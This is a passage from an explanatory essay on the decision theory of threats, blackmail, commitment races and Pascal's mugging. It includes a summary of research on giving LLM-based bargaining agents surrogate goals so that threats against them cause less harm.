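This can happen even if both have sensible beliefs. She should refuse if she thinks the chance that he is committed is below one in ten, which is the limit c/H again. He should commit if he thinks the chance that she will comply is above two in three. Suppose she thinks that 5% of threateners are committed, and he thinks that 70% of targets give in to a committed threatener. She then expects to lose 0.5 on average by refusing and 1 by complying. He expects to gain 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 by committing. Both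 fix their policies, so she refuses, he punishes her, and each gets their worst outcome in the table.

### Why a predictor can lose at Chicken

Being a good predictor doesn't necessarily help a threatener in such a contest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Suppose one driver can predict what the other will do. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the opponent's rank first and the predictor's second.

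| | The predictor swerves | The predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| His opponent swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| His opponent drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A predictor playing Chicken swerves to avoid a crash if he foresees that his opponent will drive straight, and drives straight if he foresees that she will swerve. An opponent who knows this is choosing between her best outcome and her second worst, so she drives straight and he has to swerve.

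The political scientist Steven Brams named this the *paradox of omniscience*. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) report that it occurs in six of the games in which two players have two options each and rank the outcomes without ties. Their method for imperfect predictors also works for Chicken. If the predictor is right with probability p, and we treat the ranks as payoffs, driving straight is worth 4p + (1 − p) to the predictor's opponent and swerving is worth 2p + 3(1 − p). She should drive straight whenever he does better than chance. If a crash is worth −100 to her instead of 1, she should drive straight only if he is right more than about 98% of the time.

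In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams suggests that we can see the predictor's loss as a disadvantage of knowing the future. His opponent must also know about his foreknowledge, or she has no reason to count on his swerving. So a threatener who would rather back down than punish refusal may be making a mistake if he boasts that his forecasts are nearly always right, because his target can then conclude that it is safe to refuse.

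Brams thinks a predictor may escape the paradox if the rules let the players keep making moves after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* wrote that "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses", and supposed that God would therefore refuse to play or change the payoffs. A threatener who commits himself does something similar, since he gives up the ability to respond to what he predicts.

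The threatener doesn't need to do this if he would rather punish defiance than put up with it. Brams and Kilgour think the Cuban missile crisis was such a case, although many analysts have treated it as Chicken. In their model, the United States preferred a blockade if the Soviet Union was going to withdraw its missiles and an air strike if it was going to keep them. If American leaders could predict the Soviet choice, the Soviet Union would get its second-best outcome by withdrawing the missiles and its worst by keeping them. With the outcomes' ranks used as payoffs, withdrawing was the better choice even if the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

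### What if both players think they have been foreseen?

If driving straight in Chicken works against a predictor, two players who each believe the other has foreseen their choice may both drive straight and die in the crash. The philosopher Edward McClennen used this as an objection to standard game theory, which assumes that a rational player expects her opponent to have foreseen whatever she finally decides. He argued that she could then judge each option by how well she would do if her opponent had correctly foreseen it, and two players who reasoned this way would both drive straight.

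Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, agrees that the reasoning is absurd but denies that it follows from the assumption. A player can reasonably think, "If I am going to drive straight, he expects me to," because she is confident that both of them will work out what is rational and so can infer what he expects from her own decision. It doesn't follow that if she *were* to drive straight, he would have expected it. Swerving may be the rational choice, in which case he expects her to swerve and would be surprised if she drove straight.

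Gibbard compares her to someone who is owed prizes of $58 and $67 but will receive them only if he picks the right total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at arithmetic, so if he is going to pick $130, the total is probably $130. But wanting the extra $5 doesn't give him a reason to pick $130, because the total is $125 whichever answer he picks, and a wrong answer gets him nothing.

Gibbard separates the absurd rule from the standard requirement on a rational strategy:

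- The standard requirement holds the opponent's reply fixed. If he is making his best reply to a player's strategy, she must have nothing to gain by switching to another one.
- The absurd rule lets his reply change with her choice. She imagines him making his best reply to each strategy in turn, and picks the one that then gives her the most.

In Chicken, only driving straight satisfies the absurd rule. Driving straight and swerving both satisfy the standard requirement, because each can be the right choice against an opponent who expects it. So the standard requirement doesn't require both drivers to go straight and crash, but it also doesn't determine which one should swerve.

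Gibbard's distinction separates evidential from causal decision theory, and not everyone takes his side. Fourny (2014) defends what he calls "one-boxer rationality", in which a player may think that if she were to make a certain move, her opponent would have predicted it and acted differently. She treats herself as moving first and her opponent as responding, although she doesn't believe she can cause anything in the past.

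This seems defensible when one party really does predict the other, but much less plausible when both parties use it against each other. Gibbard imagines two robots, Amma and Akua, playing the Ghanaian jumping game *ampeh*. Amma tries to jump on the same foot as Akua, and Akua tries to avoid a match. Each can read the other's whole program, but they can't both predict each other in time to respond, because then Amma would make a match and Akua would prevent it.

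Two robots, Amma and Akua, playing Chicken could both correctly predict that Amma will drive straight and Akua will swerve. But each wants to be the driver the other adapts to, and they can't both be that driver.

### The race to commit

A player who wants the other to adapt to her policy has a reason to fix it before she learns his. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can lead agents to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. He has in mind agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone has deliberately put her in a bad position, so she may be easy to exploit.

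Thinking for longer can leave her worse off. If she works out that the threatener has already committed himself to punishing refusal, complying becomes the better option, so she might have preferred not to know. But an agent who commits herself before considering whom she might meet is likely to choose badly. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is constant when others can observe an agent's thoughts and act on them, because the agent then can't bluff.

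Kokotajlo also describes a board game in which a friend announced that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo didn't give in. He doesn't seem to have had much evidence that his friend was really bound, and a threatener can't expect to get his way merely by using the word "commit".

The outcome therefore depends on which side can verify the other's commitment. Brams and Kilgour describe a driver in Chicken who rips off her steering wheel in full view of the other driver. If he couldn't see her do it, she would be unable to swerve, and her commitment would give him no reason to swerve. In the small game, a target who can prove that she is bound to refuse, and who can't be shown the threatener's commitment before she acts, gets the equilibrium in which nobody threatens her. If only the threatener can prove his commitment, she pays. When both can,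 the outcome depends on which commitment came first and whether either side agreed to look at the other's before choosing.

Better verification can solve some problems completely. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, gives the example of two programs that can read each other's code, each written to cooperate only if the other's code is the same. They can cooperate even if they follow CDT, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need assurance that the other will do its part. A threatener and his target want different outcomes, and seeing each other's code doesn't settle which of those outcomes to choose.

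### Will sophisticated agents face threats at all?

Some people sympathetic to FDT expect sophisticated agents to make very few threats against each other. A target who understands the situation refuses whenever giving in would have encouraged the threat, and a capable threatener foresees this. Turning himself into someone who always punishes refusal wouldn't help him either. If he did so because he expected targets to give in to such people, the target would refuse for the same reason, and he would have foreseen that too.

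DiGiovanni quotes a version of this argument from a writer called Udell. On this argument, an agent would win a commitment race against a sophisticated opponent only "by accident," because it would have to bind itself before it understood why doing so was useful.

DiGiovanni replies that if a target has reason to fix her policy so that others must adapt to it, the threatener has the same reason to fix his. He may expect many targets to comply if his demand doesn't depend on what they do. The target can call his commitment a mistake because it ignores her policy, but he can make the same objection to hers.

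The argument for few threats might succeed if both agents knew they reasoned the same way, so that if one chose a fair policy, the other would too. DiGiovanni, writing about how future AI systems might bargain, doubts that they could count on this. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still understand the problem differently or notice different evidence about each other. They may also have learned to bargain with different kinds of opponents, against whom different habits worked well.

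He also rejects the suggestion that updateless agents, who act on the policy they would have chosen earlier, can avoid a race. Being updateless might save them from commitments they made only because they overlooked something. But if two updateless agents both ignore what would weaken their position, including each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and each will drive straight if it expects the other to swerve.

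A commenter on DiGiovanni's post objected that an agent might read its opponent's code and see that a high demand would fail. DiGiovanni answered that reading code could equally help the agent making the high demand, if its opponent saw that it would not back down.

Yudkowsky has suggested a way for parties with different ideas of fairness to avoid a complete breakdown in bargaining. Each first offers the division it considers fair, then offers divisions that are successively worse for both, such as payoffs of (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). They stop when their offers meet. Neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, because the concessions reduce its own payoff too.

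DiGiovanni likes these properties but describes an agent, Clippy, with a reason not to take part. Clippy is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down if Clippy stays out. It worries that Friendly would demand more if it knew the procedure had made conflict less damaging. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to check what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder than checking what Friendly has done.

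DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, since they are riskier than fair ones, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But he objects to treating this as guaranteed, and that seems right. The two sides can use the same reasoning, but their circumstances may differ in ways that decide who gives way. In the small game, a collision is five times as bad for the target as for the threatener, which favours the threatener. Targets have the advantage if there are many of them and they can agree publicly to refuse, because the threatener then faces a loss of 2 from each.

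### Giving in some of the time

A target can comply sometimes, but rarely enough that a threatener doesn't expect to gain by threatening her. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page lists a post by Mikhail Samin whose title sums up this aim, *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*.

For example, suppose two people have to divide $10. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. The responder thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4. If she always accepts, the proposer makes $6 and has no reason to offer more. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, he makes slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer an even split. She still gets $4 most of the time.

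For threats, let d be the threatener's gain if the target complies and k his cost of carrying out the harm. Assume that he binds himself when he makes the threat. If she complies with probability x, he expects to gain xd − (1 − x)k. He loses on average if

x < k/(d + k).

With d = 1 and k = 2, a strategic threatener leaves her alone if she complies with any probability below 2/3, just as he would if she always refused. If she sets the probability just below 2/3 and a committed threatener threatens her anyway, she loses about (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 10) = 4 on average, instead of the 10 she would lose by always refusing. This mixed policy is therefore better than always complying if fewer than one threatener in four is committed, whereas always refusing is better than always complying only if fewer than one in ten is.

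In mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer could gain $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, the limit is about 99.9%. A target who complied slightly less often than that would still make the blackmail unprofitable. If she were threatened by mistake, she would lose about $2,000 on average, while someone who always refuses would lose $1,000,000. This greatly weakens Schwarz's objection to refusing once the letter has arrived, although she must still accept a small chance of losing $1,000,000 when she could avoid it by paying $1,000.

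The policy helps less when threats are cheap to carry out. With d fixed at 1 and a harm of 10, the limits are as follows:

| Threatener's cost k | She must comply less often than | Her average loss to a committed threatener at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.9 |

As k approaches zero, so does the probability with which she can comply without making threats worthwhile. If he loses nothing by punishing her, even a slight chance of compliance gives him reason to threaten, so she has to refuse every time. She then loses the full 10 if he is committed. If he would gain from carrying out the harm, no policy of hers can make threatening unprofitable.

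She also needs to know d and k, and he has a reason to mislead her about both. If he can quietly back down after a refusal, he loses nothing by making the threat, and she can't rely on k to deter him.

The method has another weakness against a very good predictor. It works only if he can foresee how *likely* she is to comply, but not what she will do on this occasion. Otherwise he can threaten her only when she is going to comply, and in the small game she then lost about 2/3 on average. A strict refuser would lose nothing to him. Gibbard points out that a calculation that merely imitates chance won't fool a powerful enough observer, so she needs a source of randomness that the threatener can't predict.

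### Is it a threat or a hard bargain?

A target who refuses every unwelcome demand will miss good deals. She might refuse to buy a house because the seller insists on a high price and would rather keep it than accept less. But payoffs alone don't distinguish this seller from an extortionist, because extortion, according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Alice and Bob are in effect negotiating how much Bob will pay Alice not to press her button, and any payment below $10,000 leaves both better off than if she pressed it.

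Alice and the seller look different if we ask how Bob and the buyer would have fared without them. If the seller had never existed, the buyer would have no house, which is also what happens if negotiations fail. If Alice had never existed, Bob would still have his $10,000. By this test, Alice is making a threat and the seller isn't.

Choosing the right comparison can be hard. If workers say they will strike, the workers are only declining to trade if we compare the employer's position with having no workers, but they are threatening a loss if we compare it with the contract everyone expected to continue. People's ideas about what they owe each other often determine which comparison seems natural.

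Asking why the other party would carry out the harm may be more useful for deciding whether to refuse. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments can sell it to recover its money, so it will usually go ahead even if the borrower has a policy of ignoring such warnings. Similarly, a photographer might offer an actor embarrassing pictures for $1,000 when a newspaper would pay $500. Many people would call this blackmail, but the photographer gains $500 if the actor refuses, so k is negative and refusing won't deter him. If no newspaper wants the pictures and publishing them would get him into trouble, he is relying on the actor to give in.

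Extortionists therefore have a reason to look like banks. One might send an employee who has no authority to negotiate, so that the target seems unable to change what will happen. The employee will act the same way whatever she answers, but the employer sent him in the expectation that people would pay, so refusing can still discourage the employer from sending another. If a landslide sends a boulder towards her car, however, she should get out of the way.

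### Making the threatened harm harmless

Even if neither side can be persuaded to give way, it may be possible to reduce the damage when they clash. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, study an idea that Baumann proposed in 2017. Suppose an AI agent makes business decisions for Bob, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless the agent withdraws from a market. Bob can give the agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim that he doesn't share, by instructing it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements.

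Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as bad for her to carry out and equally likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing. In the small game, the payoffs to Bob and Alice when a refuser meets a committed threatener would change from (−10, −2) to (0, −2), although the agent would still act as if 10 were at stake.

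Unlike a commitment to refuse, this doesn't take anything away from Alice, so she has no reason to race to prevent it, and Bob doesn't have to work out who would win. But he needs to convince her that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. Since the two threats would then work equally well, he may also need to make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, so that she prefers to threaten to burn the money.

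Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could get language models, the text-generating systems that run many AI agents, to behave like this. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

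For each scenario, the researchers sampled a model's decision 20 times. They wanted it to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They compared four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in a single prompt.
- They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means that they trained it further on examples of the desired responses, using 69 scenarios and keeping 32 for testing.
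- They used three separate prompts, so that a model first checked for a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally answered the translation without seeing the original.
- They used the same three steps but fine-tuned the model that did the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Across a separate set of 1,216 situations in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The single prompt changed behaviour by a little over 5% when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when they didn't.

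Some models in the study seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, so the researchers adjusted the instructions to get more varied answers. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones until the researchers instructed them not to. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced valid answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

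The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The scenarios were also simple, since the target could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. In a real dispute, Bob might respond to hostile advertisements with a campaign of his own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

The experiments tested only the agent's side of the arrangement. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the agent with each kind of threat. A threatener who doesn't understand or believe in the surrogate goal may keep threatening what Bob actually cares about.

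## Does the predictor argument defeat Pascal's mugging?

The stranger who wants $5 is making a threat, so the reasons for refusing blackmailers seem to apply to him. People who favour this solution say that a target who multiplies the harm by its probability, and then pays, has overlooked that he approaches people like her because such people pay. They think she should choose a strategy for all the muggers she might meet, and that the best strategy against blackmail is to refuse. A commitment to ignore all blackmail would then be enough to defeat the mugging, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a follower of FDT doesn't even need the commitment.

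This solution doesn't require her to change her beliefs or values. She can still think that the stranger has one chance in a million of being genuine, and that the deaths of all those people would be as bad as they sound. It also gives the right answer for most muggers. A fraud never carries out his threat, so refusing him does no harm, and if he expects a refusal he will probably try someone else. A genuine mugger who was strategic and predicted her perfectly would foresee her refusal and not threaten her. If every mugger were one or the other, she should always refuse, however large the threatened harm.

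### Being threatened as evidence

Suppose one mugger in a million is genuine, meaning that he can carry out the harm and will if the target refuses. Frauds threaten everyone, but genuine muggers threaten only people they expect to pay, and they wrongly expect 0.1% of refusers to pay.

Suppose a billion settled refusers have each been noticed by one mugger. A thousand of these muggers are genuine, and about one of the thousand threatens his target by mistake. The frauds, nearly a billion of them, make their threats anyway. A settled refuser who hears the threat should therefore put the chance that her mugger is genuine at about one in a billion (10^-9), down from one in a million (10^-6) before he spoke.

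People who would pay get no such reduction. If a billion of them attract one mugger each, and a thousand of those muggers are genuine, all thousand make their threats, so a payer's credence that her mugger is genuine stays at 10^-6. Hearing this argument doesn't by itself entitle her to the refuser's lower figure. Under FDT she may use that figure if she now decides to refuse. Under CDT she has to start from what the mugger probably predicted, and if she has always been inclined to pay, he probably predicted that she would.

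With modest stakes, the reduction makes a difference. If the harm is a million times as bad as losing the $5, a payer's expected loss from refusing equals c, so she has no reason to prefer either answer. A settled refuser's expected loss is only a thousandth of c, so she should keep her money.

But the mugger can name a larger harm. If H is 10^12 times c, refusing saves her c and exposes her to an expected harm of 10^-9 × 10^12 × c, or 1,000c.

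### How fast the risk has to fall

The same comparison can be made for policies. Let f be how often a payer is mugged, and let g be the chance that a refuser suffers an executed threat, both over the same period. If payment always prevents the harm, a policy of paying costs fc on average and a policy of refusing costs gH. Refusing is the better policy only if

gH < fc.

This extends the c/H limit on a blackmailer's error rate to a world that also contains frauds. Frauds strengthen the case for refusing because they raise f without raising g. In the example, f is about 1 and g is 10^-9, so refusing is better only if H is less than a billion times c.

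| Threatened harm | Average cost of always refusing | Refusing is better if genuine muggers wrongly threaten |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 × c | 0.001c | any share of refusers below 100% |
| 10^9 × c | c | fewer than 1 in 1,000 refusers |
| 10^12 × c | 1,000c | fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 refusers |
| 10^20 × c | 10^11 × c | fewer than 1 in 10^14 refusers |

The policy of always paying costs c in every row. As H grows, g must fall at least as fast as 1/H, or the mugger can win by naming a larger H.

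An advocate of refusing could reply that more powerful beings predict better. Anyone who can simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people could presumably simulate her too and see how she answers (in which case she may be the simulation). This seems plausible, and it would make the error rate fall as the claimed power rises. But g also depends on genuine muggers who can't predict her answer or don't care what it will be.

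Suppose 99 in 100 genuine muggers are strategic, with the same 0.1% error rate, and the other one is committed to threatening everybody and punishing refusal. Then g is 10^-6 × (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01), or about 1.1 × 10^-8, which is about eleven times its previous value. Even if the strategic muggers never made mistakes, g would still be 10^-8. When a genuine mugger does threaten a settled refuser, the chance that he is committed, and so will punish her for refusing, is about 91%, because her policy deters nearly all the strategic muggers but none of the committed ones.

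A genuine mugger who can't predict adds to g in the same way. Someone with the power to kill people wouldn't obviously be able to predict what strangers will do, and Yudkowsky's mugger never claims this ability. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the target can safely refuse only if the probability that such a mugger is threatening her is no more than about one in 3↑↑↑↑3. Nothing she could learn about muggers would justify a probability that low.

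The laws of probability don't necessarily push g down. The probabilities that a mugger can kill exactly one person, exactly two, exactly three and so on can't add up to more than 1, so they can't be at least 1/N for every number N, because the total would be infinite. But a few numbers can still have far more than their share of the probability, and under Occam's razor the numbers with short descriptions do, including 3↑↑↑↑3.

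### Why would he want five dollars?

The predictor argument assumes that the mugger wants the money and would rather not carry out the harm. But someone who can kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people has little use for $5 and could probably take it without asking.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, treat this oddity as evidence. They extend Bostrom's dialogue with the mugger's Boss, who can supposedly do anything that is metaphysically possible, and a Mysterious Stranger, who remarks that someone so powerful would hardly bother with Pascal's wallet. People without superpowers are much more likely than people with them to try to get wallets in alleys, so by Bayes' theorem the attempt is evidence that the mugger has none. Hiller and Hasan conclude, against both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that hearing the mugger's claim shouldn't make Pascal any more confident that it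 is true.

This is a good reason to lower the probability, but it has the same limit as the selection effect. Suppose a being with vast powers is a thousand times less likely than a fraud to ask for $5. A settled refuser's credence falls from 10^-9 to 10^-12, and she breaks even when H is 10^12 times c. The mugger can offset this by making H a thousand times larger. The improbability of the request also levels off as H rises, because a being who can kill a googol people (10^100) has no more need of $5 than one who can kill 3↑↑↑↑3.

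The mugger can also give a reason for wanting the money. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger describes the bargain as foreign trade, because Pascal's currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension, and mentions a great many orphans who would benefit. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the mugger wants a video of the encounter to make a point at a decision theory conference. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post suggested that such a being might threaten people just to test them. These stories are all unlikely, but their probability doesn't fall in proportion to the number of lives at stake.

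Another commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that even a genuine mugger has an incentive to exaggerate. If killing people really is easier for him than earning $5, he might as well multiply the number of victims by ten and ask for $6 or $10. The reply was that such doubts are far too small to offset the number of threatened deaths. Even if the target thinks there is only one chance in the square root of 3↑↑↑3 that the mugger is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths is still the square root of 3↑↑↑3.

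The mugger's obscure motive may weaken the predictor argument more than it weakens the mugging. If killing 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes him no effort, he has little reason to leave refusers alone, and if he is running a test, he may find refusers as interesting as payers. So the oddity of the request makes him less believable, but also less likely to be strategic if he is genuine. It also raises the possibility that he would punish people for paying.

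### Muggers who punish payment

Hiller and Hasan's main argument adapts the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager, that worshipping one god may offend another. Their Mysterious Stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal turns down 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss and that one of the mugger's companions then gives him the same number of days for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been insisting that nothing possible has a probability of zero. In a threat, the corresponding possibility is a being who kills all those people if the target pays.

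Hiller and Hasan think the mugger tricks Pascal by making one remote possibility salient, so that he includes it in his calculation but leaves out equally remote possibilities on the other side. Their reply requires that for every unlikely outcome of handing over the wallet, there is an unlikely outcome of keeping it that is just as good and, as far as Pascal can tell, just as probable. He can then ignore both sets.

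They don't think Pascal should ignore small probabilities in general. The mugger might knock him out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these possibilities has a tiny probability, but stepping away makes all of them less likely and creates no matching set of dangers, so Pascal takes several steps back.

If the symmetry is exact, this argument succeeds where the predictor argument fails. The harm is then equally likely whether the target pays or refuses, so she has no reason to pay, however large H is. The target doesn't need to know whether the mugger is strategic, committed or unable to predict anything.

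Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reply. In his original post, he allowed that the many gods cancel out in Pascal's Wager, but only because infinite rewards are all the same size. *Pascal's Muggle* adds that even if two possibilities with finite stakes balanced perfectly before the mugger spoke, his words would upset the balance, because he would be more likely to say them under one than the other. Suppose the target gives a probability of 10^-15 to a being who punishes refusal and the same to one who punishes payment. If the mugger's words make the first 1% more likely than the second, the difference is 10^-17. If either being would do $10^20 of harm, paying $5 then prevents a net $1,000 of expected harm.

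A defender of the symmetry could answer that a being who wanted to punish people for giving in to threats would have to threaten them first, and would say just what the stranger says. This makes the stranger's words weaker evidence than they seem, but it gives no reason to think that beings who punish giving in are as common as beings who punish refusal. A robber with a gun is more likely to shoot people who refuse than people who pay. If he claims to have a ray gun, we believe him less, but we don't conclude that he is just as likely to fire it at people who pay.

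Hiller and Hasan accept such asymmetries for ordinary dangers but deny them for stories that violate what we take to be the causal order of the world. Their argument works only if the asymmetry vanishes completely somewhere between the gun and the magic powers, and it is hard to see why it would. They say Pascal has no reason to assign more expected value to one set of possibilities than to the other. That may be true, but as Weatherson argued about Dr. Evil and his duplicate, having no idea which of two things is more likely isn't the same as knowing they are equally likely. If the target's best guess leaned even slightly either way, it would determine her decision. She might then have to refuse, but in that case she ought also to give up $1,000 for the chance to refuse.

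### The cost of being known to pay

The example so far allows each payer to be mugged only once, but someone known to pay can expect more muggings. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him with a few unfounded assertions about big numbers, and that once word got around, the world would contain no acceptable outcomes for him. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares an agent who pays to a "money pump", someone others can exploit repeatedly.

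Repeated muggings raise f. If a payer is mugged 1,000 times and a refuser only once, always paying costs 1,000c. With g at 10^-9, refusing is then better until H reaches 10^12 times c, rather than 10^9 times c. But f can't rise forever, because the muggers have to stop when the payer has nothing left. If everything she could lose is worth W to her, refusing is better only if gH is less than W. For someone with $1 million and nothing else to lose, a threatened harm of more than $10^15 makes paying the better policy again.

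A participant in a discussion called *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* tried to turn this exploitation into a proof that paying is wrong. He argued that if a mugger can get $5 by naming a large enough number, the same method can get him $100, a house, a year of the victim's slavery or the victim's lifetime as the mugger's mind-controlled puppet. It can't be right to become a puppet because somebody recited some numbers, so it can't be right to pay the $5. Someone replied that even his worst example, nuclear missiles killing billions of people, was nowhere near as bad as any conceivable probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. Someone who accepts the calculation for $5 therefore has no obvious point at which to refuse a larger demand.

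The participant then gave a better argument. Someone who has given all her money to frauds can't pay when a genuine mugger arrives, so paying now could leave her unable to save lives later. Enormous numbers of lives are then at stake whether she pays or refuses, but this is a reason to be selective about whom she pays, not to refuse every mugger. If she has only $5 and expects a more convincing mugger next week, she should keep it for him, and when the most convincing mugger she ever expects to meet asks for it, she should pay. The participant said he would probably give in to a mugger who, unlike all the earlier ones, appeared out of thin air.

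### Offers, and muggings without a mugger

A mugger can avoid the argument against giving in to blackmail by promising a reward, as Bostrom's does. A policy of refusing still protects Pascal from frauds, but it also turns away genuine benefactors. Prediction makes matters worse for Pascal. An Operator of the Seventh Dimension who wanted wallets and could foresee people's answers would take his offers to people who were going to accept. Refusers would never hear from him and would miss the 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

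Most threats can be turned into offers. Instead of threatening to kill people, the mugger can say that they are about to die anyway and that he will save them for $5. They would still have died if he had never existed, so by the test that distinguished Alice from the house seller, he is not threatening anybody. Yudkowsky made this change when he retold his story in *Pascal's Muggle*, where the mugger offers to save people in his simulations from dying. The calculation that troubled Yudkowsky is the same in both versions.

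The problem can also arise without a mugger. One contributor to *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* said that anyone vulnerable to the mugging could mug herself, since she can think of the same hypotheses. Another said that the existence of monotheistic religion is weak evidence for a god who tortures people eternally for stealing from the cookie jar, and asked whether an AI should therefore destroy all cookie jars. He thought not, but only because some other far-fetched hypothesis would probably matter more.

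In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub suggests that a descendant of Pascal buy him a pint. The argument rests on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. As Hiller and Hasan describe the argument, expected utility theory would require us to make even our smallest decisions for the sake of humanity's long-term welfare. They think that at least some of the risks Balfour discusses are offset by equal risks on the other side. A policy of refusing blackmail doesn't help with any of these risks, because nobody is waiting to see whether we give in.

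### Remedies that do not depend on prediction

The predictor argument fails against very large threats because g need not fall as H rises. One fix is to assume that the target's utility is *bounded*. Extra deaths then eventually make almost no difference to her, so H has a maximum and g only has to be below some fixed number.

That number may still be tiny. Suppose she values the lives of the eight billion people now alive at $1 million each, so that losing them all would be as bad for her as losing $8 × 10^15. If her utility function allows harms that large, and a payer is mugged once, refusing to pay $5 is the better policy only if g is below about 6 × 10^-16.

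A bound also leads to strange preferences. A participant in *Alternate approaches to Pascal’s Mugging* who leaned towards this remedy let G stand for a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. He admitted that he would have to prefer the first of these gambles to the second:

- He has a 1/G chance of living G + 1 years, and otherwise lives 3↑↑↑3 years.
- He has a 1/G chance of living G years, and otherwise lives 4↑↑↑↑4 years.

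He gives up a vastly longer life that he is almost certain to get, in order to gain one year in a case that will almost certainly never arise. He doubted that unbounded utility was any better. With an unbounded function, he would have to give up a guaranteed 3↑↑↑3 good years for humanity for a 1/G chance of 4↑↑↑↑4, even if losing the gamble meant that everyone would be tortured for a thousand years and all life would then end.

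*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI might make itself immune by changing its own values. In its example, an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and someone who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips unless the AI hands over a few resources. The AI could rewrite its utility function so that giving in no longer maximises it. But it has to use its present values to decide whether to do so. If the rewrite changes only how the AI answers threats, those values favour rewriting only when gH is less than fc, so the AI is no better off than a target choosing whether to adopt a policy of refusing.

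A second remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Once g is below the threshold, H no longer matters. The selection effect could help here, because it lowers a settled refuser's credence from one in a million, which many people would take seriously, to one in a billion, which they might not. But this remedy faces the difficulty that Hiller and Hasan raised with the knockout. If Pascal set the probability for each quadrillionth of a second to zero, he would see no danger in standing next to the mugger.

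Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reaches a similar result without a threshold. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney proposes rejecting stochastically dominated options. When an agent is sufficiently uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains, this rule still requires her to take many ordinary gambles that maximise expected value. It doesn't require her to take a gamble whose advantage depends on a small enough probability of an extreme payoff, so she may keep her $5 even when paying has the higher expected value.

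Robin Hanson's *leverage penalty* best fits the gap in the predictor argument, because it makes g fall as H rises. If N people exist, only a few can decide the fate of all N, so the target should assign a probability of roughly 1/N to being one of them before looking at her evidence. When the mugger doubles the number of victims, he halves the probability that she can save them. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* likewise proposes a prior probability that falls linearly, to limit how much an agent can lose. *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* calls responses "dogmatic" if they assume with extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, and considers them the most promising justification for refusing to pay.

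In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky shows how this confidence might lead someone to reject strong evidence. The mugger tears a hole in the sky, and the target still won't believe that he can save a googolplex of lives. Days later, a colleague shows her simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. She rejects them too, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and she thinks nobody alive today could have so much influence.

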